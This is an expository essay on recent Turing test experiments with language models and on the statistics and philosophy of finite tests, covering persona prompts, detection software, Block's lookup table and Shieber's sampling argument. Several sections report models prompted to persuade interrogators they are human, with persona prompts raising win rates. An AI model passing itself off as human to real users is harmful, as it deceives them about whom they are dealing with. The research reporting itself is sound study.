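Some of the models received a persona prompt, with instructions to imitate an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received a minimal prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that they were human. Both prompts included background that a human witness would have, such as recent news and the reward for taking part. The chatbot ELIZA served as a weak opponent. The table gives the win rates.

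| Machine witness | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

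Across both groups, the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The same pool of interrogators met both versions in random order, so the prompt is the only plausible cause of the increase. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than a chatbot from the 1960s.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and the two models after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The 73% figure therefore describes the best combination they had found, and a typical prompt might do much worse. The selection did not bias the figure, because the games in the main study were new.

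Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at picking the human. Both models met this criterion in both groups when they had the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen also registered a stronger prediction, that the machine would win significantly more than 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 did so in both groups, but Llama 3.1 did so only among the online workers.

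Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can be more convincing as a human than a real person is because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit that idea better. The human witnesses also had no script, while GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Perhaps they would have done as well as the model with the same instructions.

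### The same game with 15 minutes

Jones and Bergen then ran a preregistered replication in which every game lasted 15 minutes and nobody could stop early. It had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They replaced the withdrawn GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and gave it the same persona prompt. They accessed GPT-5 as "gpt-5-chat-latest", a name that does not identify a fixed version.

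Interrogators picked the human in 61 of 150 games (41%) against GPT-5, 67 of 151 (44%) against Llama 3.1, and 79 of 95 (83%) against ELIZA. Both language models therefore passed again, though GPT-5's win rate of 59% was only just significantly above 50%.

Among online workers, GPT-4.5 had won 76% of its five-minute games, which is 16 points more than GPT-5 won in 15 minutes. Nobody can say how much of that gap comes from the extra time, because the model changed as well. Llama 3.1 allows a cleaner comparison, since it played both versions of the game with the persona prompt against people from Prolific. Its win rate was 65% with the short limit and 56% with the long one, a difference of nine points. The standard error of that difference is

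√(0.60 × 0.40 × (1/139 + 1/151)) ≈ 0.058,

or about six points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the longer game therefore runs from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 2. Fifteen minutes did not enable interrogators to beat chance, but it may have helped them a good deal.

### A machine in place of a man

In Turing's original game, a man pretends to be a woman while a real woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, interpret Turing as asking whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man, which would make the man's success rate the standard.

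Temtsin and colleagues ran both games without a time limit. When a man imitated a woman, interrogators picked the real woman in 16 of 37 games (43%). When GPT-4-Turbo imitated a human, they picked the real human in 36 of 37 (97%). One sentence in the results section swaps the two figures, but the abstract and the tables both give them as reported here. Interrogators guessing at random would be right in 36 or more games about once in 3.6 billion sets of 37, so 37 games are enough to show that this model failed under these conditions.

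Restrepo Echavarría had earlier reported ten three-party games with ChatGPT-4, in which interrogators were right nine times. They said they recognized the machine because it answered more intelligently than the human. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, partly because there were only ten games. Nine out of ten is good evidence that these interrogators did better than guessing, which would produce a score this high about 1% of the time. How much better is uncertain, since the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%. The result also doesn't show how the model would do with another prompt.

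### Half an hour or more in Finnish

The Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2 had no time limit either. Segersven and Henttonen report that games took 30 to 100 minutes. Each participant was an interrogator in one game and a human witness in another, switching between the two on the same screen. Interrogators sent each question to both witnesses and saw the two answers at the same time. They had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict, and asked about five on average.

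The interrogators gave 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong ones, and three that count as undecided because they gave them the lowest confidence rating. The model met Segersven and Henttonen's registered pass criterion, which was that accuracy would not differ significantly from chance.

The test software prompted ChatGPT 5.2 to make each answer about as long as the human's. This stopped interrogators from identifying the machine by its long answers, a clue that might only have reflected the set-up. But it also gave the model information about the other witness that no human participant had. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that they cannot tell how much this affected the outcome.

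### A pass is a failure to find a difference

A machine usually passes a Turing test when researchers fail to find a difference, so small samples and inattentive interrogators make passing easier. In most other experiments, researchers must find a difference to announce a discovery, and a small sample makes that harder.

In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt won 32 of 76 games (42%) among online workers, which is not significantly below 50%. If it had won the same share of 254 games, the number that the persona version played across both groups, the result would have been significantly below 50%. A model with the same ability could therefore pass or fail depending on the number of games.

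The Finnish criterion has this weakness too. If all 36 verdicts had been clear, the statistical test that Segersven and Henttonen used would have failed the model only if at least 24 were correct. If Finnish interrogators can pick out the human 60% of the time, the model would still pass about three such experiments in four. That accuracy is realistic. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million players talked to either a person or a language model for two minutes and were right in 60% of their chats with models. With so many players, this result was clearly better than chance.

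Testers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how close to 50% is close enough, then requiring the data to show that accuracy lies within that margin. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests. If the margin is 5 points, one test has to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more, and the other has to rule out 45% or less. If both succeed at the 5% significance level, the testers have positive evidence that interrogators' accuracy is within 5 points of chance.

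This takes a lot of games. Suppose the true accuracy is exactly 50% and the testers want an 80% chance that both tests will succeed. The number of games they need is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 860.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level of each test, and the 1.282 comes from the 20% risk of missing the result, split equally between the two tests. The number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a 10-point margin needs a quarter as many games as a 5-point margin, about 215. Testers who only want to rule out that interrogators do more than 5 points better than chance need just one of the two tests and about 620 games.

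In the Finnish test, 17 of 36 games ended in a correct verdict, which is 47%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 63%. Without the three undecided verdicts, the interval runs from 35% to 67%. The result is consistent both with people guessing at random and with people being right 60% of the time. By the formula above, 36 games are enough only for a margin of about 24 points. The result is still useful because it rules out anything like the 97% accuracy against GPT-4-Turbo, and because it went against the researchers' prediction.

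This problem hardly affects some of Jones and Bergen's results. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% in 254 games has a 95% interval from about 67% to 78%, so interrogators did choose it more often than the real human. Each interrogator met GPT-4.5 at most once, which makes the verdicts nearly independent, although the same human witnesses appeared in several games. For Llama 3.1 in the 15-minute games, the interval for identification accuracy runs from 37% to 52%, so interrogators were probably at most slightly better than chance. Llama 3.1's pass among the students is the weakest. The students were right 55% of the time, with an interval from 45% to 64%, so the data do not show whether they could tell the model from a human.

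Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitates one of them in text chats, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The friends chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, a human friend competed with the machine to imitate the same person, and the interrogators chose the machine seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that so few rounds could reveal only large effects, and call both figures suggestive.

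### What ELIZA shows about the interrogators

A large sample does not help if interrogators are not trying. People who guess without reading the replies will be right about half the time, so every machine will pass. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, since people who can reliably spot it must be reading at least some of the replies.

The check succeeded, but ELIZA still won 23% of its five-minute games. Suppose attentive interrogators always spotted it and the rest guessed. Half of all guesses are wrong, so 46% of verdicts would have been guesses. That much guessing can hide a real ability. If interrogators guessed in 46% of games and were right in 65% of the others, their overall accuracy would be

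0.46 × 0.50 + 0.54 × 0.65 ≈ 0.58,

and a test with few games might well miss it. The true amount of guessing was probably lower, because some people chose ELIZA for a reason. One of them wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". Guessing also cannot explain GPT-4.5's success, since it pulls win rates towards 50% and GPT-4.5 won 73%.

ELIZA is so weak that spotting it does not show that interrogators could notice a subtler difference. The models with the minimal prompt provide a harder check. Students picked the human in 72% of their games against GPT-4.5 with that prompt, so they could recognise a modern language model that had not been given a persona.

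Segersven and Henttonen report no weak control of this kind. Their participants did give a reason after every question, however, and the reasons suggest that they were paying attention. In 23 cases someone took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and only two of those judgements were correct while 15 were wrong. Over the 58 judgements that rested on any feature of language, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 20. Over the other 120, right answers outnumbered wrong ones by about 16. The result near 50% therefore seems to come from good and bad clues cancelling out. (The two researchers sorted the reasons into categories themselves, and at first they disagreed on 39% of them.)

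Other work confirms that the conversations contain clues that people miss. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, used software to identify the conversation with the human witness in each of 557 pairs from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Human judges were right on 54.6% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, was right on 89%, and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 on 78%. Much of the human judges' difficulty came from the persona prompt, which reduced their accuracy from 69% to 40%. It reduced Claude's from 96% to 59% but made little difference to GPTZero's. But GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time, presumably because ELIZA doesn't write like the language models GPTZero was built to detect.

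The comparison is a little unfair to the human judges, because the software is newer than the models it was judging and may have been trained on their output. But Hager and colleagues trained a simple program on part of the labelled conversations, and it also reached 78% on the rest, so the conversations do contain detectable patterns.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separate two reasons why a machine might pass. Its text may contain no information about where it came from, or the interrogator may fail to use the information that is there. They tested more than 3,800 people on pairs of written answers to short stories, without any live conversation. People did better than chance at telling human answers from GPT-4's and GPT-5's, but they did worse with GPT-5's. GPT-5 was better than people at spotting answers from its own generation of models. A statistical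 model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, so at least in this task, the text contained information that people failed to use.

Turing's forecast was about an average human interrogator, so the success of detection software does not turn a pass into a failure. It does limit what can be concluded from Jones and Bergen's result, which shows that people did not notice a difference but does not show that there was none.

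### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The next table compares the main results. A lower identification accuracy is better for the machine.

| Test | Model and prompt | Time | Correct verdicts | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, students | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | Up to 5 minutes | 33 of 107 (31%) | Not significantly better than chance |
| Jones and Bergen, online workers | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | Up to 5 minutes | 36 of 147 (24%) | The same |
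| Jones and Bergen, long games | GPT-5, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 61 of 150 (41%) | The same |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 36 of 37 (97%) | Comparison with a man imitating a woman |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, prompt written by the model | No limit | 17 of 36 (47%) | Not significantly different from chance |

Any two rows in the table differ in more than one respect, so the effect of time or of the model cannot be read directly from it. The two groups in the five-minute games come closest to differing in only one respect, but they had different human witnesses as well as different interrogators, and Jones and Bergen adapted the prompt slightly to each group. Some of the possible explanations can still be checked against evidence from within a single study.

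The pass criterion doesn't explain the GPT-4-Turbo result, because 97% would fail under every rule in the table, but it matters in closer cases. Giunti distinguishes absolute criteria, such as an accuracy of 50%, from relative ones, which compare the machine's performance with a human's. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a two-party version in which the interrogator talks to a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore passes if the threshold is 50% but fails if it has to do as well as people. The rules in the table also give different results for GPT-4.5. Interrogators' accuracy against it was so low that it differed significantly from chance, so GPT-4.5 would fail the Finnish criterion, read literally, even though low accuracy means that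 it seemed human.

The prompt has the largest effect that anyone has measured directly. Changing it raised GPT-4.5's result from 36% to 73%. In *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 50 people read transcripts of earlier two-party games. They took GPT-4o for a human 30% of the time when it had a minimal prompt, 64% when the prompt asked for a sarcastic, moody character, and 84% when it asked for informal writing with spelling mistakes. A less effective prompt could therefore account for much of GPT-4-Turbo's failure.

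It is debatable whether this dependence on prompts weakens the claim that the models pass. Jones and Bergen think it doesn't, since every computer program needs instructions, and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. In the UC San Diego press release *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls it "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". The opposing view is that the people who wrote the prompts supplied part of the performance, because they know how to pass as human. In Jones and Bergen's test, the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human, even though the minimal prompt told them what the test was.

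The Finnish test is relevant to this dispute because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions. They called for a student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details now and then, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This persona closely resembles Jones and Bergen's. Perhaps newer models can work out what seems human. But the preprint with the earlier persona prompt had been public since March 2025, so the model may also have learned the persona from it or from discussions of it.

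Results also depend on who the interrogators are. Llama 3.1 with the persona prompt won 65% of its games among online workers and 45% among students, a gap of 19 points with a standard error of about 6. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could ask each other about things they had in common, such as the latest slang or places to eat on campus. They found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots, but they did not recruit experts in AI or psychology. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right, but its answers about fear and training discipline were unconvincing.

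Interrogators in Temtsin and colleagues' study mistook GPT-4-Turbo for a human in 3% of games, while those in Jones and Bergen's study mistook even ELIZA for a human in 23% of games. Unless GPT-4-Turbo is much easier to spot than ELIZA, this suggests that Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators were more careful or had more time. If so, a better model or prompt would explain only part of the disagreement between the studies.

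Time alone is a weak explanation. The Finnish interrogators had as long as they wanted and still did no better than chance. However, they asked only about five questions each, so having more time does not necessarily lead to more thorough questioning. In Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, people exchanged far more messages than in the short ones, but the result for Llama 3.1 is consistent with either a large effect of time or none.

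GPT-4-Turbo's age must have contributed to its failure in the three-party test, but nobody has isolated that effect. GPT-4 did fairly well in the two-party test with a carefully chosen prompt, but the three-party test is harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. The two results therefore don't establish whether GPT-4-Turbo failed because of its age or because of the harder format.

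A team could give Llama 3.1 the persona prompt and test it under Temtsin and colleagues' conditions, with their kind of interrogators and no time limit. This would separate these explanations better than testing another new combination of model and language. If Llama still won about half its games, the earlier failure would have come from the model or the prompt. If interrogators identified it as the machine nearly every time, the five-minute results would depend heavily on hurried or casual questioning.

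### Two readings of the same results

One reading is that researchers have replicated the pass. Language models given a persona passed among students, among online workers, in games three times as long, and in a second language with a different research team. The models came only from OpenAI and Meta, but the successes do not depend on a single model. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) gives some further support from a looser group format. In its test, 17 people and 19 language models all questioned one another, and participants sometimes took the models for humans.

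The other reading is that the pass holds only for certain prompts, interrogators and ways of running the game. Without the persona prompt, students identified GPT-4.5 in 72% of games. When people had unlimited time and faced an older model, they were almost never wrong. Most of the successes also come from one team using one persona prompt, which it had selected because it worked well. The Finnish team is independent, but its test was too small to establish that interrogators' accuracy was close to chance.

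Some language models, with a well-chosen persona, can pass as human in conversations of 5 to 15 minutes with people who have no special training. The evidence includes large samples, a control, and a win rate well above 50%, so it does not rest on a null result. But none of these experiments is a reproduction in the ACM's terms, because no second team ran the original test on the original models. Jones and Bergen have published their data, code and prompts, so another team could rerun their test with Llama 3.1, though no longer with GPT-4.5.

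The second reading is right about the claim that people cannot tell language models from humans. That claim covers every prompt, question and questioner, so 36 correct verdicts out of 37 refute it. Supporters can instead claim that the best models now pass under any conditions, but the experiments with those models have mostly sampled short exchanges between ordinary people. Small talk appeared in 61% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning appeared in only 12%.

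## Whether a finite test can stand for every possible input

The interrogators in these experiments mostly made small talk, but the rules let them type anything, and a broad claim about a machine covers everything they might have typed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word. Each extra word then multiplies the number of typical texts by about 2⁵, or 32. Fifty words of questions allow some

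2^(5 × 50) = 2²⁵⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁷⁵

typical inputs. Jones and Bergen's five-minute study, the largest of these experiments, had 1,023 games.

Programmers face the same problem with ordinary software. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A program that has given a thousand right answers may still fail on the next input.

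Maguire, Moser and Maguire, in *A clarification on Turing’s test and its implications for machine intelligence*, prove this for any system that an observer can question but not open. Suppose the observer wants to know whether a box correctly answers every yes-or-no question of some unlimited kind, such as whether a given number is prime. The observer may ask any finite number of questions, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and must then accept or reject the box. Take a box that the observer accepts, and pick a question that the observer did not ask it. Now build a second box that gives the same answers as the first, except that it gets this question wrong. The observer will ask the second box the same questions, receive the same answers and wrongly accept it. (An observer who rejects every box avoids this mistake, but is wrong about a box that always answers correctly.)

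A finite test can still provide good evidence, even though the proof rules out certainty. Even if the second box is wrong about a single number, few people would object to the claim that it recognises nearly all primes. So it matters whether a claim is about all valid inputs or only most of them, and how the testers chose the inputs they tried.

### A machine with every reply in store

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that could handle every input in a test of fixed length without thinking. Its programmers list everything an interrogator could type at the start of a one-hour conversation and write one sensible reply to each. For each reply, they list everything the interrogator could type next, write a reply to that, and continue until they have covered the full hour. During the test, the machine only looks up the conversation so far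 and types the stored reply. It would pass, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy noted that one could in principle design a machine with "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to all possible inputs. Such a machine would satisfy what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking, but it would not think in the ordinary sense of the word.

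Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any questions. His machine has that capacity for an hour, so if it isn't intelligent, intelligence must also depend on how a system arrives at its replies. Nobody could build the machine, but in an online comment posted as NedBlock (2010), Block explained that this does not matter because "the point is a conceptual one".

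Block's machine would not fail on the inputs that nobody tried, because its programmers stored replies to those too. Anyone who tested it with a thousand conversations would be right to conclude that it could handle the rest, but wrong to conclude that it thinks. If its programmers had instead guessed which thousand conversations would take place, they could have stored replies for only those, and the machine would pass but have no stored reply for any other conversation. A model that has memorised the answers to a published benchmark has a milder form of this fault.

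### What McDermott objects to

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks that people accept Block's argument because they have not pictured the table. He lets an interrogator type up to 500 characters per turn, which allows about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ different messages, nearly all of them gibberish. Requiring mostly common words still leaves about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. Over fifty turns the table grows to roughly 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰ entries. (McDermott prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip in the multiplication, but both numbers are far beyond anything physical.)

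Block suggested that programmers might shrink the table with tricks, such as storing one reply with a blank for the interrogator's name. McDermott answers that a few tricks would barely reduce a table this large. A program with enough tricks to make it fit in a computer would have to handle grammar, meaning and changes of topic, and would no longer be trivial. He therefore insists that the table be complete. This seems right, and it matters for real tests because people often infer from Block's argument that a slightly bigger chatbot could pass by trickery, which the argument does not support.

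McDermott also asks who wrote the replies. An actor who secretly answered the interrogator over a text link would be cheating. If a vast team of actors instead prepared a reply to each possible next message before it arrived, the interrogator would still be talking to the actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually finish the whole table of replies before the test begins. McDermott finds no step at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people made this way.

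Block accepts much of that description. He explained in a 2010 comment that the whole idea is to use live, intelligent humans to store the replies. If the intelligence belongs to the programmers, then passing the test does not show that the machine is intelligent, which was his point. Disqualifying the table does not help an interrogator, who cannot tell from a conversation where the replies came from.

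In his last objection, which does not involve the actors, McDermott assumes that a computer program could model a human mind well enough to pass, since otherwise there would be little point in discussing the test. Compilers, the programs that translate code into a form computers can run, often speed code up by working out results in advance. McDermott shows that a long series of such mechanical steps would turn the model of a mind into Block's table, a list of "if" statements with one for each possible conversation. The program's behaviour stays the same throughout, and no single step seems to remove its intelligence, so McDermott concludes that we cannot rule out that the table is intelligent.

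This argument is ingenious but not decisive. Small steps can add up to a large difference, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain. One could also reply that the thinking happened during the conversion, when the compiler worked out the model's reaction to every possible conversation, and that the finished table only records the results. The compiler would then have the same role as Block's programmers.

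Repeating the test might expose some of these machines. McDermott points out that the table works only if interrogators can't compare notes, because it gives the same replies to anyone who types the same messages. Block's first version would escape this check, since it stored many sensible conversations and picked at random among those that fitted the exchange so far.

### What a random sample can show

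The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and therefore that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006), he argues that passing can still prove intelligence in a slightly weaker sense, with a tiny chance of error. His first premise is that a system that passes enough rounds of at least a minute almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly without using an enormous table. His second is that any system with such a capacity is intelligent.

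The premise about intelligence adds a condition to the view Block attacked, to exclude his machine. Block had considered a similar condition, but held that a test of behaviour could not check it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, a longer version of the argument, Shieber (2007) says that he has answered only Block and that some other objection might still succeed. People who think no program could understand anything will reject the premise whatever the test result. The rest of the argument is about what a test can establish.

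Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science. Suppose a prover claims to know that two large networks have different structures, and you can't check this yourself. You secretly choose one of the networks at random, relabel all its points, and ask the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a sufficiently able prover can always tell. If they are the same, the relabelled copy could have come from either network, so the prover has to guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. You can make the chance of error as small as you like by repeating the test, though you never see a conventional proof.

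To apply this to conversation, Shieber defines two thresholds:

- tl is the share of all possible conversations in which a system must reply sensibly to count as having a general capacity.
- ts is the share of the sampled conversations in which it must do so to pass the test. It has to be higher than tl, to leave room for luck.

If the testers draw k conversations at random, the chance that a system below tl nevertheless scores above ts is less than

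exp(−ck), where c = (ts − tl)² / (2(1 − tl)).

Shieber's example sets tl at 1/2 and ts at 3/4, which makes c equal to 1/16. With 1,000 conversations, the chance of wrongly crediting a system with the capacity is below exp(−62.5), or about 7 in 10²⁸. With 300, it is below exp(−18.75), or about 7 in 10⁹. Shieber's 2006 paper gives a chance on the order of 1 in 10¹⁰ for 300 conversations. The 2007 version repeats this figure and adds that one would expect no false positives in a population the size of humanity. By his formula, there could be nearly 60 false positives among eight billion people. This error doesn't undermine the argument, because the formula gives only an upper limit, and a tighter calculation puts the chance below 1 in 10¹⁷.

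The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. Likewise, a poll of a thousand randomly chosen voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. If testers could choose conversations at random, it would hardly matter that they had tried only a thousand out of 10⁷⁵.

A threshold of one half is low, since a system that talked nonsense in four conversations out of ten would still count as having a general capacity. Shieber says that readers can choose a stricter threshold, but the test then needs more conversations. The following table uses his formula to calculate how many, with ts always halfway between tl and 100%.

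| Share of all conversations it must handle (tl) | Share of the sample needed to pass (ts) | Conversations needed for an error below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 111 |
| 90% | 95% | 553 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 5,527 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 55,263 |

Reducing the permitted share of bad conversations to a tenth of its previous value multiplies the number of conversations needed by ten. No value of k is large enough for a threshold of 100%, as expected from the proof by Maguire and colleagues.

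The thresholds are also not win rates, since a machine that replied exactly as people do would win only half its games in a three-party test. Shieber's formula requires someone to judge whether each conversation was sensible on its own, and the Turing tests described above recorded no such judgement.

### Why a table runs out of room

Block's machine could handle every conversation in a random sample if its table were complete, so sampling alone doesn't exclude it. Shieber excludes it by calculating how much it would have to store. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of typical conversations, so a table that covers even half of them soon becomes too large to fit in the universe.

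For the size of the universe's memory, Shieber starts from an estimate by physicists of about 10¹²⁰ bits and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The table is full when the number of possible conversations reaches this limit, at

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 bits.

At five bits per word, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at 200 words per minute. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the universe's storage capacity, so even a huge error in estimating that capacity would make little difference. Shieber calculates that if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still be full after about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

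This step depends on the sampling argument. A machine that has held a thousand sensible conversations may have stored exactly those thousand, which would take very little memory. The physical limit matters only once the sample has shown that the machine could also have handled most of the conversations that did not take place.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit on how long a conversation a lookup table could cover by accounting for signal travel time. With updated figures, Shieber's earlier method gives 36.6 seconds for a table that fills the universe. But such a table would be useless in conversation, because light would take billions of years to bring a reply from its far parts. A reply that must arrive within 36.6 seconds can come from no more than 36.6 light-seconds away. A table of that radius holds much less and can cover only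 27.2 seconds of conversation. Reducing the radius again to 27.2 light-seconds gives 27.1 seconds, where the calculation converges.

The new limit doesn't depend on the age or size of the universe, but it still assumes that the machine stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. If storage is instead limited by a region's surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests, the table could cover only about 18 seconds of conversation. A table a mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds. Shieber concludes that a test this short would not be a Turing test.

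The calculation convincingly answers the worry that a real machine might be Block's. It does not affect Block's conceptual point, since he never said that the machine could exist. It also rules out only machines that store whole conversations. A program can memorise many answers and use rules or learned patterns for the rest, and the calculation does not limit how long such a program can keep up a conversation. Anyone who suspects that a language model has memorised part of a test has to look for specific evidence of that.

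### Nobody draws questions at random

Shieber's formula requires the testers to draw each conversation independently and uniformly at random from all possible conversations. This is the weakest part of his argument, because no interrogator chooses conversations in anything like this way.

It isn't clear that testers should sample at random from all possible conversations. If that means all strings of characters, almost every draw is gibberish, and a program that always typed "Sorry, I don't follow" would reply sensibly nearly every time and pass, despite being useless. Testers could instead sample from what people usually type, giving common questions more weight than rare ones. That would be a sensible sample, but it would only support a claim about usual questions.

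Shieber mentions the problem in a footnote, observing that interrogators can choose new questions in response to earlier results. He says that in theory this can make errors dramatically rarer. That is true when interrogators are looking for weaknesses, but those in recent experiments mostly were not. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, note that only 3% of conversations in the latest tests with human interrogators used logic or mathematics.

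The difference is serious when failures cluster in a region that people rarely visit. Suppose a machine breaks down whenever a question has a certain unusual form. Suppose also that such questions make up 40% of all valid inputs but occur in only one human conversation in 10,000. If testers drew questions at random, the chance of ten questions all missing the region would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If ordinary people hold a thousand conversations instead, the chance that they all miss it is

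(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Ten random questions would almost certainly reveal the fault, but a thousand human conversations probably would not. It would take about 30,000 conversations with the same kind of people to have a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who suspected the fault could find it with one question.

The importance of a fault that appears in about one in ten thousand conversations depends on the claim. Turing's forecast concerns an average interrogator, so ordinary conversations are the right ones to sample, and a question that nobody asks does no harm. But the fault disproves the claim that the machine can answer whatever a person might ask. It also matters to anyone who deploys the machine. If the machine held ten million conversations a day with people like those in the test, about a thousand would run into the fault.

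A test can entirely miss some regions of the possible inputs, such as whole languages. If the rules allow any language, most valid inputs are not in English, but an English-speaking interrogator will hardly ever use other languages. An English test therefore cannot show how a model does in Finnish, and Segersven and Henttonen had to run a separate experiment to find out.

Maguire and colleagues give a reason to trust a finite test even without random draws. They compare the Turing test to an exam, which is good if there is no easier way to pass it than knowing the subject. A two-hour exam can't cover everything, but if its questions are varied and unpredictable, the easiest way to do well is to know the subject.

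This describes well how people judge one another, and it explains why a skilled interrogator can learn more from ten questions than from a hundred pleasantries. But examiners know from long experience what else a student who can solve one problem can usually solve, and they have less reason to expect a machine's abilities to go together in the same way. A machine might write a good essay on a proof and then get a simple sum wrong, which an examiner of students would hardly think to check. Maguire and colleagues themselves hold that no one can ever finally establish that a test is reliable, so the tests also have to be tested.

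### When no failures turn up

Testers sometimes report that a system made no mistakes. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

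p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about one conversation in 330. After 36, the number of games in the Finnish test, it could be 8%. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

The failure must be something a tester can recognise in a single conversation, such as a false statement or a contradiction. Correctly identifying the machine in a Turing test doesn't count, because a judge would correctly identify even a perfect imitator about half the time.

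Like Shieber's formula, the rule applies only to the population the trials were drawn from. If a machine gets through 1,000 casual chats without a failure, the rule puts its failure rate in casual chats below 0.3% but gives no limit for any other kind of input. In the example of the unusual questions, the testers would most likely see no failures and correctly report a rate below 0.3% for the questions people actually ask, even though the machine failed on 40% of all the valid questions they could ask.

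The answers also need to be independent. If a team asks a program the same 100 questions ten times each, it gets 1,000 answers to only 100 questions. If the program always gives the same answer to the same question, n is 100, and the limit for new questions of the same kind is 3% instead of 0.3%. Repeated runs do not improve the test's coverage, which is how well the inputs tried represent all valid inputs.

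The rule also does not apply to a deliberate search. If a skilled interrogator spends a week looking for weaknesses and finds none, that may be better evidence than 1,000 casual chats, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The interrogator did not draw questions from any population, and the result depends on how good the search was.

### Letting a machine choose the questions

In May 2026 Mitropolsky and colleagues proposed a test that accepts this dependence on the questioner and builds it into the definition of passing. Their Generalized Turing Test compares any two systems, A and B, and does not need a human. A copy of B, called the distinguisher, talks by text with an unknown partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A, with instructions to imitate B. The distinguisher then decides which it was. A passes against B if

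Pr(the distinguisher is right) ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 0.1, for example, A passes if B is right no more than 60% of the time. The ordinary Turing test has the same structure, with people as both the targets of the imitation and the interrogators. As with any such margin, testers need enough games to show that the accuracy lies within it.

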